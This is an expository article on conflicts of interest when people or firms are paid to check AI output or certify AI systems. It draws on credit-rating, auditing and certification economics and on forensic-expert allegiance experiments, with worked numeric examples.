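# Conflicts of interest in paid verification of AI output

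## What is sold when people are paid to check AI work

In paid verification of AI output, a person or firm (the verifier) is paid to check either a piece of work produced by an AI system or the system itself, and to state whether it passes. The assessed party is whoever answers for the work or the system, such as a consultancy with an AI-drafted report or a company that sells a chatbot. A relying party, such as a customer, patient, investor or court, acts on the verifier's result. Often the assessed party both chooses and pays the verifier, an arrangement called assessed-party-pays (issuer-pays in credit rating).

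Paid verification creates a conflict of interest because the party being assessed usually wants a clean result, while the verifier wants the fee and, if possible, future work. Accountants have faced a version of this conflict for well over a century. AI changes how much work needs checking and how much that work costs to produce.

### Why checking became a product

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model the change as two costs that move at different speeds. For any task, the cost to automate it ($c_A$) and the cost for a human to verify the result ($c_H$) are

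$$c_A = \frac{H}{K_C\,(A + K_{IP})}, \qquad c_H = w(S)\cdot\frac{t}{S}.$$

$H$ stands for how complicated the task is, $K_C$ for computing power, and $A$ and $K_{IP}$ for public and private knowledge. As computing power grows, the first cost falls. In the second formula, $S$ is the checker's accumulated experience, $w(S)$ is what someone with that experience charges, and $t$ is the time until the result is known, which can be milliseconds for an error that a compiler catches or years for a venture capital investment. More computing power doesn't help with any of these. Experience takes years to build, and experienced people charge more. If their pay rises faster than their experience, hiring a better expert makes the check faster but more expensive.

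In the model, a firm buys a check only when its cost, $c_H$, is below some budget $B$, which depends on how much of the damage from bad work the firm would bear. Where harm is slow to appear or falls on other people, $B$ is small and the work goes out unchecked. Buyers then cannot tell careful sellers from careless ones, and the careful ones lose business because they have higher costs. Economists call this a lemons market, after the slang for bad used cars.

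This is theory, with no measured costs behind it, and part of the conclusion is true by definition, because Catalini and colleagues count a check that software can do, such as running a unit test on code, as execution rather than verification. They also accept that some work, including mathematical proofs, is far easier to check than to produce. The scarcity therefore applies to the checks that remain once the easy ones are excluded. But those remaining checks, such as whether advice is sound, a summary is fair or a design will hold, are roughly what people are now paid to do.

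Using a second AI system as the checker is cheap, but Catalini and colleagues object that a checker with the same blind spots as the producer will miss the same errors while everyone's confidence rises. Some managers do it anyway. Woollacott (2026), in *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs*, reports a survey of UK business leaders by the research company GWI, in which 56% had made a major decision on an AI-generated insight that later turned out to be wrong or misleading. Demand for human help also seems to be growing, although the evidence is thin and concerns cleanup, which is repair and only partly checking. Southern (2026), in *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says*, relays a Guardian count of freelance listings for cleaning up AI work, along with freelancers' complaints that clients offer too little for it.

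People pay outsiders to check work for two reasons. Some want to know whether the work is right but lack the time or knowledge to check it themselves. Others are selling the work and need to convince customers who will not take their word that it is right. If the checker approves faulty work, the first kind of buyer loses money, but the second may gain, at least until the error is discovered.

### A document, a signature and a system

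The simplest product is a review of one text. AI Output Auditor, a very small service, charges $49 for a single review, $149 for a batch and $299 for a review of a whole workflow, according to its *Human QA for AI-generated work*. It limits the $49 review to roughly 750 words and quotes a typical turnaround of 24 to 48 hours. The client gets a score, a list of problems and a recommendation to use, edit or discard the text. In the sample report, an AI-written support reply scores 72 out of 100 because it promises a refund date when nobody has looked up the order. Vappingo's *AI Content Editing* starts at six cents a word, or $45 for 750 words.

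This is the most direct check of output among the products on sale, since a person reads the text that the client will use. It is still shallower than it may sound. In the refund example, the reviewer cannot see the order system, so they can only flag the promise as unsupported. For facts, names and numbers, the $49 buys a list of claims that the client should verify before use.

Clients also pay for a professional's signature. If a design firm has an AI system draft the calculations for a steel staircase and pays a licensed engineer to review and seal them, it gets both the engineer's reading of the calculations and a named person who answers to a licensing board and possibly to a court. Catalini and colleagues emphasize the second. In their account, a client who hires an expert is paying for someone to carry responsibility over the years in which a fault might emerge, rather than for "inspection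 minutes." Liability gives the engineer a reason to check properly, but that reason is only as strong as the chance that a fault will surface and that someone will trace it back. The permit office accepts the seal whether the engineer spent two days on the calculations or ten minutes, so the firm can get most of what it wanted without any check.

The largest product is an assessment of a whole AI system. In 2025 a start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched AIUC-1, a certification scheme for AI agents (systems that take actions as well as produce text). *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), by Schellman, the first audit firm to work under the scheme, describes a process that takes four to eight weeks. AIUC's staff look for gaps in the client's policies and safeguards, help the client close them, and then test the agent with hostile inputs to see whether it leaks data,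 invents facts or misuses its tools. The auditor then examines the evidence and decides whether the agent meets the scheme's requirements.

Only the testing stage examines output, and only a sample that the testers prompted. A customer who gets an answer from a certified agent next month has no assurance about that answer. The agent may also have changed by then. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that changes to a model or its surrounding software can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks. AIUC retests every quarter, which helps. Other certificates concern output even less directly. ISO 42001, an international standard, covers how an organisation manages its AI, and Compact's *AI assurance strategies for black box models* points out that the companion standard for ISO 42001 auditors does not extend to individual AI systems.

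### Why buyers cannot judge a check

A credence good is one that the buyer cannot fully judge even after using it. The term comes from Darby and Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973). *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, gives the standard examples of purchases that are easy to judge: everyone knows what petrol is, a shopper can inspect clothes before buying, and a drinker learns about a wine by opening it.

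Car repair is the usual example. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, describe a driver who can tell whether the car now runs, but not whether it needed a new part or whether the mechanic fitted one. The seller can do too little (undertreatment), do too much (overtreatment), or do a small job and bill for a large one (overcharging). A reviewer paid to check AI output can do the same by skimming, padding a report with trivial objections to look diligent, or billing for a full read that never happened.

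The buyer of a check is in one respect worse off than the driver, because a check is almost entirely diagnosis and the buyer can't see how much effort went into it. Dulleck and Kerschbamer's main model covers sellers who know what the customer needs and may lie about it, and they deliberately set aside the problem of invisible diagnostic effort. A driver can follow the old advice to ask the mechanic for the replaced part. The rough equivalent for a checked text is tracked changes and margin comments, both of which Vappingo supplies, but these exist only where the editor found something to change. If the text was fine, the client receives the same clean page from a careful reader as from someone who never opened the file.

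Clients learn little from experience about whether a reviewer is doing the work, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 5 in every 100 AI-written documents contain a serious error. A careful reviewer catches four of the five and passes 96 documents, while a reviewer who reads nothing passes all 100. If one in five of the missed errors is eventually discovered, the idle reviewer's clients discover a bad pass about once in 100 documents, and the careful reviewer's clients about once in 500. If the AI system then improves so that only 1 document in 100 has a serious error, the idle reviewer's clients discover a bad pass once in 500 documents. A client who orders ten reviews a month would wait about four years, on average, to discover the first one. Better AI therefore makes a worthless check harder to notice. Careful reviewers also produce long runs without a single failure, so a client who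 became suspicious of such a run could be wrong.

### Four questions about any arrangement

Who chooses the verifier? Who pays? Who relies on the result? Who sees an unfavourable one? Most of what matters about incentives in this market is in the answers. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), on audits of algorithms, finds clear precedent for auditors compromised by selection or payment, and for findings that stay behind a nondisclosure agreement unless the audited company chooses to share them. For common ways of checking AI work the answers look like this:

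| Arrangement | Chooses | Pays | Relies | Sees an unfavourable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document review for the buyer's own use | Buyer | Buyer | Buyer | Buyer |
| Document review to show to a client | Supplier of the document | Supplier | Client | Supplier, who may keep it quiet |
| Engineer's seal on AI-drafted calculations | Design firm | Design firm | Permit office, people who use the building | Design firm |
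| AIUC-1 certificate | Vendor of the AI agent | Vendor | Vendor's customers | Vendor, AIUC and the auditor |

The first two rows can describe the same service, sold by the same reviewer at the same price. They differ only in what the buyer does with the report, and the reviewer may not know which use the buyer intends. Other sellers target buyers who need to convince someone. Pearl, for example, offers businesses expert verification of AI answers that their customers will read, and recommends it as a way to build trust.

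The last column gets less attention than the question of who pays, and it probably deserves more. Secrecy often has a decent reason, such as protecting a client's private data or an unreleased product, but it also means that a failed check may never be disclosed. Brundage and colleagues note that developers of the most advanced models can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on non-public information.

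### Rubber-stamping, verifier shopping and fee dependence

Rubber-stamping means passing work without checking it to the promised standard. For example, an editor who promised to read a 40-page report might read the first three pages, fix some commas and return it as approved. Even an editor who doesn't care about the verdict has a reason to do this, because reading takes time and the client cannot see whether it happened.

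In verifier shopping, the assessed party asks several verifiers, or asks several times, and uses only the most favourable result. A software company might send the same chatbot to three reviewers and show customers the one good score. This can work even if every verifier is honest and careful. If each of three careful reviewers has an independent 20% chance of missing a particular fault, the chance that at least one passes the chatbot is $1 - 0.8^3$, or about 49%. A vendor can also shop before any work starts, by picking an auditor with a reputation for being easy. AIUC-1 vendors already have some choice, since both Schellman and BSI, a British standards and certification firm, sell the controls audit.

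A different problem is fee dependence, in which a verifier relies on a client's future payments and could lose income by reporting an unfavourable finding. For example, a reviewer who earns half her income from one marketing agency reads every word of its biggest campaign and finds a false claim, but knows that a blunt report could lose her the account. Fee dependence can bias her judgement even when she has checked thoroughly, so a closer inspection of her working hours would not reveal the problem.

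### Three older industries

Markets for checking AI work are too young to have much of a record, so most of the evidence has to come from elsewhere.

Credit rating agencies such as Moody's grade how likely a borrower is to repay. The borrower chooses and pays the agency, and investors rely on the grade. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, calls this the closest precedent for the AIUC-1 scheme, and notes that having borrowers pay for ratings contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC also sells insurance for the agents it certifies, and its founders reply that a lax certificate would cost them money. That reply applies only to agents AIUC insures, and only to the extent that AIUC keeps the risk itself. The comparison with ratings is weaker when it comes to later outcomes, because researchers can compare decades of ratings with bond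 defaults, which happen on known dates, while an AI-written market analysis has no equivalent event.

Drug makers pay contract research organisations to run all or part of their clinical trials. The organisations' staff visit hospitals and compare the reported data with patients' records. Regulators, doctors and patients rely on the result. The drug maker wants the drug to succeed but also needs data that a regulator will accept, so its interest in a clean report is mixed. The hospitals under review do not pay the reviewers. A regulator can also inspect the files on site and reject the trial, a check that does not exist for a $49 document review.

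Content moderation resembles AI checking in that workers make thousands of small, cheap judgements a day, few of which anyone looks at again. A social media platform pays a vendor, whose employees decide which posts break the platform's rules. The people who wrote the posts neither choose nor pay the vendor, so this is not assessed-party-pays, and the platform usually has little stake in the decision on any single post. Most of the expected harm comes from pressure on speed and price. Moderation also differs from AI checking in that users can complain when their posts are removed, while nobody complains when a reviewer misses an error in AI output.

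### What different kinds of evidence can show

An economist can use a model to work out which incentives would be enough to produce a failure and whether a remedy could work in principle. Bova et al. (2024), for instance, model a government that wants to encourage AI auditing but cannot tell good auditors from bad, and find that such a government can easily set up incentives that prevent a lasting market. An economist cannot determine from a model how often real governments do this.

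Experimenters can vary one thing, such as who pays, and attribute the difference in behaviour to it. According to *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), people in laboratory markets for credence goods strategise poorly but still cooperate moderately because they care somewhat about one another. Short experiments with small stakes make it harder to test whether people would still show that concern if they relied on a large client for their income.

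Statistics from real markets cover cases where large sums are at stake, but verifiers are not assigned at random. A borrower who approaches three rating agencies may differ from one who approaches a single agency in ways that also affect repayment, so researchers have to find an accident or rule change that separates the effect of approaching more agencies from those differences. Court files and inspection reports contain details that the other sources lack, such as the hours a verifier actually spent and the emails in which a client pressured the verifier. But these files exist only because someone got caught, so they can't show what share of all checks are worthless.

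## Economic models of a verifier paid by the party it checks

Most economic models of verification treat cheating as a bet. A reviewer who skips the reading saves money now but risks a loss later. An auditor who keeps quiet about a fault makes a similar bet, as does a vendor who hides a bad review and pays for another. Each bet can be written as a short inequality, but it isn't always obvious which numbers determine the outcome.

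### When a real check pays

Suppose a careful reading of an AI-written document costs a reviewer $40 in time, and a glance costs $2. The careful reading finds every serious fault and the glance finds none. Serious faults occur in 5% of documents, and 10% of those the reviewer misses eventually come to light. When one does, the reviewer suffers a penalty $P$, such as a refund, a lawsuit or lost business.

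Glancing saves $38. It costs the reviewer $P$ only if the document is faulty and somebody finds out, so a reviewer who cares only about money will read carefully when

$$0.05 \times 0.10 \times P > 38, \quad \text{that is, when } P > 7{,}600.$$

The fee doesn't appear, because the reviewer collects it either way. Paying more per document doesn't make the reviewer more careful unless the reviewer stands to lose future fees, in which case those fees are part of $P$.

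If the AI system improves so that only 1% of documents are faulty, $P$ must exceed $38,000. The same is true if a cheap automated check removes four in five faults before the reviewer sees the document. Fahn and Li, writing about AI in organisations, say that people do scrutinise work less once an algorithm has checked it.

Checking less might be the right response to fewer faults, but it can also raise the total cost. Suppose each missed fault costs the people who rely on the document $10,000, and the reviewer must repay all of it if the fault is discovered. When 5% of documents are faulty, glancing carries an expected penalty of $50, so the reviewer reads carefully. When 1% are faulty, the expected penalty is only $10, so the reviewer glances, although a careful reading would prevent $100 of expected harm for an extra $38. The total cost per document, including the reviewer's time and the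 harm, rises from $40 to $102 even though the AI system makes a fifth as many errors.

The reviewer's incentive is too weak here because they face no consequences for nine in ten of the faults they miss. A penalty of ten times the harm would correct for that, but few freelancers could pay $100,000. The client can also make discovery more likely, for instance by planting known errors among the real documents. The example also overestimates how many faults careful readers catch. If they catch only 80%, the two thresholds rise to $9,500 and $47,500.

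De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, reach a similar result with a different model. Someone such as an architect or a doctor gets a recommendation from an AI system and can pay to check whether it rests on sound information. The check exposes a hallucination with probability $m$ and never raises a false alarm. If the AI system is reliable with probability $p$, the check finds a hallucination with probability $m(1-p)$. With $m$ at 0.8, raising reliability from 90% to 98% cuts that probability from 8% to 1.6%. De Chiara and colleagues find that better baseline technology can stop people from checking when checking is still desirable, and that when people get better at checking, the AI system can end up inefficiently inaccurate.

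De Chiara and colleagues mainly study who should be liable for the harm. If the user is liable, the user has the right incentives to check, but the developer has little reason to invest in accuracy. If the developer is liable, the developer has the right incentives to invest in accuracy, but the user has little reason to check. De Chiara and colleagues favour user liability only where getting users to check is critical, and they expect the case for developer liability to strengthen as the technology improves. Users in this model check for themselves rather than hire a verifier, so checking can fail even without a conflict of interest.

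### The client a verifier cannot afford to lose

A verifier can also do the work and find a fault but not report it. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, defined audit quality as the chance that an auditor both discovers a breach in the client's accounting system and reports it. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, list this as one of the two most cited definitions in the field. The two chances multiply, so a reviewer who finds 80% of faults but reports only half of what she finds reports 40% of all faults. Training her to find more faults would not make her report a larger share of them.

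DeAngelo's explanation for the silence starts with the cost to a client of changing auditors, since a new auditor has to learn the client's books. The incumbent can therefore charge somewhat more than the work costs each year. It loses this profit if the client leaves, which gives the client leverage. But an auditor who gives in to one client risks the profit from all the others.

Suppose every client is worth the same future profit $V$, and the auditor has $n$ clients besides the one with the problem. An unfavourable finding loses that client with probability 0.5. A false pass comes to light with probability 0.05, and then all the others leave. Honesty is the cheaper course when

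$$0.05 \times n \times V > 0.5 \times V, \quad \text{that is, when } n > 10.$$

$V$ cancels, so the value of a client doesn't matter as long as all clients are worth the same. If they aren't, reporting a problem has a smaller expected loss than hiding it only when the remaining clients are together worth more than ten times the client with the problem, so no client can safely account for more than about 9% of the business. For a reviewer who earns half her income from one marketing agency, the expected loss from reporting a fault in that agency's work is ten times the expected loss from hiding it.

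DeAngelo concluded that larger audit firms should be more honest because they have more to lose, but there are reasons to doubt how far this holds. Arthur Andersen was among the largest audit firms in the world when it approved Enron's false accounts, allegedly in return for lucrative additional work. Even if a firm has thousands of clients, the partner who decides what to report may depend heavily on one of them.

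The argument also requires the verifier's other clients to leave when a false pass comes to light. When the assessed party pays, it isn't clear why they would, since they are also buying clean results and some might even prefer a verifier known to be lenient. They leave only if the relying parties stop accepting the verifier's word, which makes its approval worthless to them. Investors knew Andersen's name, but someone who reads an AI-drafted market analysis probably doesn't know which freelancer reviewed it, so can't hold a past failure against that person.

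### Shopping among honest verifiers

Suppose a vendor can approach $n$ careful and truthful verifiers, each of whom independently passes a given faulty item with probability 0.2. The chance that at least one would pass it is $1 - 0.8^n$. Suppose also that 5% of items are faulty, sound items always pass, and vendors of faulty items keep trying until one verifier passes the item or all $n$ have rejected it.

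| Verifiers tried | Chance that a faulty item gets a pass | Share of passed items that are faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 36% | 1.9% |
| 3 | 48.8% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 67.2% | 3.4% |

One honest check cuts a relying party's risk from 5% to 1%. If the vendor can try five times, most of that protection is lost, even though every verifier is still honest. At $49 a review and a 20% chance of passing, another attempt is worth buying whenever a pass is worth more than $245 to the vendor. Lower prices help honest buyers, but they also make it cheaper to keep trying until a verifier passes the output.

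This calculation depends heavily on the verifiers being independent, which is doubtful for AI work. If all five paste the document into the same AI tool and accept its answer, they will tend to miss the same faults. In the extreme case, where they always agree, a faulty item passes with probability 20% however many verifiers the vendor asks, so the vendor gains nothing by shopping. The customer also gains nothing from a second opinion. A customer who requires passes from three independent verifiers lets through only 0.8% of faulty items ($0.2^3$), but if the three always agree, the figure is still 20%, at three times the price of one check. If the tool's answer changes from one run to the next, shopping becomes possible again and costs less, since a vendor, or a reviewer who wants to please one, can rerun the tool until it approves.

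Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, based a theory of credit ratings on the same idea. Each rating agency in their model produces an honest, unbiased estimate, which is too high as often as it is too low. The published ratings are biased because the issuer (the borrower selling the bond) sees the estimates and publishes the ones it likes.

The bias grows with how much honest raters disagree. Suppose a chatbot deserves a score of 70, and reviewers' scores scatter around that in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points. One reviewer's score averages 70, but the best of three averages about 74. If the chatbot is harder to judge and the standard deviation is 10, the best of three averages about 78. Skreta and Veldkamp used this effect to explain how ratings could become inflated as securities grew more complex, without any agency lowering its standards.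 Adding agencies increases the bias, because the issuer has more scores to pick from.

Readers who knew that a vendor had bought three reviews and shown only one could remove the bias by subtracting the expected four or eight points. Skreta and Veldkamp therefore have to assume that some investors take the published rating at face value. That assumption seems safe for AI reviews, because customers usually can't find out how many reviews the vendor bought.

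### Raters who can also lie

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2009) combines shopping with raters who are willing to lie. An investment is good or bad with equal probability, and only bad ones can default, with probability $p$. A rater receives a private signal that is correct with probability $e$ and then proposes a rating. The issuer pays the fee $\varphi$ only if it chooses to publish the rating. Since no issuer wants to publish a bad rating, the rater earns nothing from proposing one.

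Now suppose the signal is bad. An honest rater gives up the fee and keeps its future profits, which are worth $\rho$. A dishonest one collects $\varphi$, but with probability $ep$ the investment defaults, investors realise that the rater lied, and the future profits are gone. The rater therefore inflates when

$$\varphi > e\,p\,\rho.$$

With $e = 0.9$, $p = 0.2$ and $\rho = 200$, any fee above 36 is enough to buy a good rating.

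Whether an issuer would pay that much depends on how many investors trust the rating. Sophisticated investors understand the rater's incentives and ignore a rating that is always good. Trusting investors, a share $\alpha$ of the total, believe it and buy two units instead of one. If a unit is worth $V^G$ to someone who believes the good rating and $V^0$ to someone with no information, an inflated rating is worth $2\alpha V^G - V^0$ to the issuer. Suppose a unit pays 100 if there is no default and nothing otherwise, so that $V^G$ is 98 and $V^0$ is 90. If half of investors are trusting, the inflated rating is worth 8 and the rater stays honest, but if 80% are trusting, it is worth about 67 and the rater lies. A boom shifts both sides of the inequality toward lying, because more people trust ratings and fewer bad investments default.

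These trusting investors may have little personal reason to question a rating. In a revised version of the paper, Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010) suggest as examples pension fund managers, whose pay hardly depends on how the investments turn out, and anyone required by regulations to hold highly rated assets. Corporate buyers of AI agents may include many people in the same position. A purchasing manager who needs a certificate on file before signing has little personal reason to ask how the vendor got it.

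Bolton and colleagues find that adding a second rater makes the market less efficient for a broad range of parameters, and for all parameters in a two-period extension where reputation arises within the model. If honest raters each independently misread 10% of bad investments as good, 10% of bad investments get a good rating from a single rater, but 19% get at least one from a pair, and the issuer publishes only the good rating. The effect of competition on lying is less clear. The 2009 version of the paper assumes that a second good rating adds less value than the first, so each of two raters has less to gain from inflating than a single rater would, but each also has less future business to protect. Evidence from the bond market after a third agency gained ground fits the view that competition makes ratings worse, though a model this simple can't settle how much of the decline in quality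 came from issuers shopping for good ratings.

The model also distinguishes remedies that are easy to confuse. If the issuer must pay upfront regardless of the rating, the rater no longer has a reason to inflate it. The issuer can still hide the result, so Bolton and colleagues would also require disclosure of every rating. But a rater who has already been paid has less reason to invest in accuracy, so they suggest oversight of rating methods. AI Output Auditor charges a flat price per review, which is close to an upfront fee. This gives the reviewer little reason to lie for the sake of one job, although the prospect of repeat business is still a reason to lie, and it doesn't reduce the temptation to review the output only briefly.

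### What a certificate leaves out

A certifier can also be truthful and still tell buyers very little. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, studied a monopoly certifier that chooses how much of what it learns to publish. In a class of markets, its best choice is to reveal only whether quality is above some minimal standard, and it can still capture a large share of the gains.

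For example, suppose products are worth anything from 0 to 100 with equal probability, sellers know the value of theirs, and buyers assume that an uncertified product is worthless. If the certifier passes everything and publishes nothing more, a certified product sells for the average value, 50, and every seller will pay almost 50 for certification because they would get nothing without it. The certifier would earn much less by publishing exact values, because sellers of poor products wouldn't pay to have them exposed. If buyers also realise that some uncertified products are decent, the most the certifier can earn by publishing exact values is an average of 12.5 per product, by charging 25, which only sellers of the better half will pay.

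Sellers have similar preferences when they choose the test themselves. In *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019) show that the test and disclosure policy that emerge make an undisclosed result look as bad as possible, and that simple pass/fail certificates are then likely to dominate the market. They find that a regulator could improve matters by raising the standard for a pass. Vendors of AI agents might likewise settle on pass/fail certificates even if buyers would learn far more from detailed test results, so the popularity of these certificates would be weak evidence of their value to buyers.

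One advantage of a certificate that reveals almost nothing is that sellers have no reason to bribe the certifier for a better result. *Opacity and Honest Certification* (2013) makes this point about Lizzeri's model, but adds that such opacity works only if quality is fixed. Sellers who choose how much to spend on quality need to know that buyers will see the difference.

Lizzeri also found that competition among certifiers can lead to full disclosure, which looks like the opposite of what Bolton and colleagues found. But certifiers in Lizzeri's model commit in advance to a disclosure rule and can't lie, while raters in Bolton's model can lie and some investors believe them. The market for checking AI work currently looks more like Bolton's model, so customers probably shouldn't count on competition to make reviews more informative.

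Even full and truthful disclosure may not be enough if few buyers understand it. Zhang, Li and Bao (2026), in *AI as a Credence Good*, model two AI companies that each choose between a reliable system and one that is cheaper and faster but makes more errors. The reliable company can buy certification, but only some users understand it. If the reliable system saves a user $10 in expected errors and its slowness costs $3, it is better by $7. But if only a quarter of users understand the certificate, its average perceived advantage is $0.25 \times 10 - 3$, or minus 50 cents. Zhang and colleagues identify a range of costs in which both companies sell the unreliable system, although total welfare would be higher if one of them sold the reliable one.

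Zhang and colleagues compare three policies. Standardised certification helps more users recognise reliability, while a minimum standard bans the unreliable system even for uses where errors hardly matter. Liability makes errors expensive for the company whether or not users can recognise reliability. They argue that these policies are not substitutes, and the example supports this. But they assume that the certificate is always true, and so leave out the conflict of interest. A verifier that inflates its results would make the problem worse, because users who learned to read certificates would be relying on false information.

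### The price of a good reputation

Rating agencies' standard answer to this concern is that cheating would ruin them. Standard & Poor's told the US Securities and Exchange Commission in 2002 that the value of its ratings business depended wholly on the market's continued confidence. The argument has some force, because nobody has a reason to pay for results that nobody believes, so a verifier caught cheating loses its future income.

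The size of the deposit depends on the profit margin. In the reviewer example, suppose the whole penalty is lost future work, so that $7,600 of future profit has to be at stake. At a fee of $60, careful work earns $20 a document, and $7,600 is the profit on 380 future documents. At $49, it is the profit on about 840. If clients bargain the fee down to $40, the cost of careful work, the reviewer has no future profit to protect and loses this reason to work carefully.

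*Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (Strausz, 2004) models a certifier that can take bribes. Product quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and a product is worth its quality to a buyer. The certifier can measure quality exactly at cost $c$ and charges a price $p$. Owners of the better products pay for certification, and the rest sell uncertified products for $p$ on average. A false certificate of top quality would raise the selling price of an uncertified product from $p$ to 1, so its seller would pay a bribe of at most $1 - p$. A bribe may be worth less to the certifier than it costs the seller, for example when it is paid as extra consulting work, so Strausz multiplies it by a factor $\lambda$ of at most 1.

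If buyers discover a false certificate, the certifier never works again. Demand for honest certification in each period is $1 - 2p$, and each job earns $p - c$. If $r$ is the rate at which the certifier discounts profits from one period to the next, Strausz's condition for honesty becomes

$$\frac{(1-2p)(p-c)}{r} \;\geq\; \lambda(1-p).$$

The left side is the present value of all future honest profit, and the right side is the largest bribe. With $c = 0$, $\lambda = 1$ and a period of one year, a certifier charging 0.05 stays honest only if its discount rate is below about 5%. At 0.25, the price a profit-maximising monopolist would choose, the limit is about 17%. The limit peaks at a slightly higher price, which is how Strausz reaches the odd conclusion that honesty sometimes requires a price above the monopoly price, but the difference is tiny in this version. Low prices weaken the incentive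 to stay honest much more, and that probably matters more for $49 reviews.

Splitting the market has a similar effect. If two certifiers share the work at a price of 0.25, each has half as much to lose by taking the same bribe, and the limit falls from about 17% to 8%. Strausz concludes that honest certification is a natural monopoly. This argument against competition differs from the one about shopping because it would hold even if vendors had to publish every result.

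The same logic applies to certifiers that skip the work. Strausz mentions a German laboratory that carried out about 40,000 unreliable tests of cattle for BSE (mad cow disease), which led the government to recall the meat of 26,000 animals. The main motive was apparently to cut costs, and the producers knew the testing was sloppy.

This result depends on buyers discovering false certificates. In Strausz's model, buyers learn the true quality of every product after using it and, as Stolper points out in describing the model, detect every inflated certificate. That may be roughly true for a product like a toaster, but many buyers of AI-written advice never learn whether it was correct. If only one false certificate in ten comes to light, the certifier's expected loss falls to a tenth, and the limit on its discount rate drops from about 17% to 1.7%, a rate that hardly any business is patient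 enough to meet. In Stolper's own model, inflated certificates are a normal part of the market.

Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, found that concern for reputation is enough to discipline rating agencies only if a sufficiently large share of an agency's income comes from sources other than rating complex products. Otherwise an agency can build a reputation with accurate ratings and then exploit it by selling inflated ones. On this account, a long clean record is weak reassurance, because an agency that later inflates its ratings would first build the same record. Mathis and colleagues propose a "platform-pays" model, in which a central platform, rather than the issuer, hires and pays the agency.

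The value of a good reputation also changes over time. In *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, Bar-Isaac and Shapiro tie it to current fees, default rates, competition for skilled analysts and expectations about the future, all of which shift between booms and recessions. A rating agency has less incentive to be honest when fees are high and few failures are visible, and a booming industry can also hire away its skilled analysts. A market for verifying AI work would have several of these features at once if it grew quickly while the AI systems improved.

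Mariano questions the common view that rating agencies would be reliable without conflicts of interest, and argues that concern for reputation can itself make a rater less accurate. For instance, a reviewer who suspects an error in a report that everyone else admires may decide that it is safer to agree with them. If she approves the report and it turns out to be wrong, others will have made the same mistake, but if she objects and is wrong, the mistake is hers alone. A reviewer may be similarly reluctant to contradict an AI tool that her clients trust.

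A further problem is that verifying AI systems is new, so no firm has a long record of certifying AI agents or much of a reputation for it to lose. An established company such as BSI still risks its reputation in other fields, and by the reasoning of Mathis and colleagues, its income from those fields should help keep it honest. A start-up that only verifies AI lacks this protection, and an established company's protection weakens if its AI work becomes worth more than the rest of its business.

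## Laboratory experiments on paid judgement and on people checking AI

In most economic models, a verifier who passes faulty work does so deliberately, after weighing the consequences. Psychologists have studied whether people also drift unintentionally toward the view of whoever hired them. They test this by having people judge the same material for opposing sides.

### One set of files, two employers

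About twenty US states can confine sex offenders after their prison sentences end if a court finds them still dangerous. Lawyers on both sides hire psychologists to score the risk, and in real cases the scores tend to favour the side that hired the expert. Because this could result from lawyers picking sympathetic experts, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, randomly assigned 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to a side and paid them to score the same offenders.

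According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, only four of the experts guessed that the job was a deception. A group of 118 came for free training on two scoring tools, and 108 returned three weeks later to score files at $100 each. Each spent 15 minutes with a lawyer who claimed to work for either the prosecution or the defence. He told the defence group that not every sex offender poses a high risk, and the prosecution group that the offenders it brings to trial are more likely than others to reoffend. He also hinted at future work.

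One tool was the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), on which offenders can score up to 40 points for traits such as glibness or superficial charm. On three of the four files, prosecution experts gave scores about three points higher on average than defence experts did. The fourth offender was so low in psychopathy that there was little room for a gap. Across the measures, the effect size ($d$, the gap between the two averages divided by the typical spread of scores) reached 0.85. If scores follow a bell curve, this means a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, instead of the 50% expected with no gap. In 29% of all possible pairings of a prosecution expert with a defence expert, the prosecution expert's PCL-R score was more than six points higher, which should happen by chance less than 3% of the time.

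The other tool, the Static-99R, relies mostly on recorded facts, such as age and previous convictions. With this tool, the difference was statistically significant for only one of the four offenders. An expert has little room to favour anyone when counting convictions, but can read the same interview as evidence for or against superficial charm. By the same reasoning, payment should distort a reviewer's view of whether an AI-written summary is fair more than it distorts a check that the cited documents exist.

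Even with a structured score, experts can choose how to report it. Chevalier and colleagues surveyed 109 experts who evaluate sex offenders. According to Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation*, those who usually worked for the defence were more likely to favour reporting practices that made the risk look as low as possible.

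Experts on the same side also disagreed widely. For one offender, *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe* (2013) gives a range of about 12 to 35 points among prosecution experts and 17 to 34 among defence experts. This disagreement makes shopping for a favourable verifier look at least as worrying as verifiers' loyalty to whoever hires them. The experiment had no neutral group, but if working for either side moved scores by the same amount, that shift was at most about 0.4 standard deviations. Picking the highest of three honest scores shifts the result by about 0.85 standard deviations.

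Outside the laboratory, experts also choose their clients. In *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, Neal (2016) asked 206 forensic psychologists whom they would work for in death penalty cases. Most would work for anyone, but 9% would work for the defence and not the prosecution, while none would do the reverse. The 9% were the strongest opponents of the death penalty.

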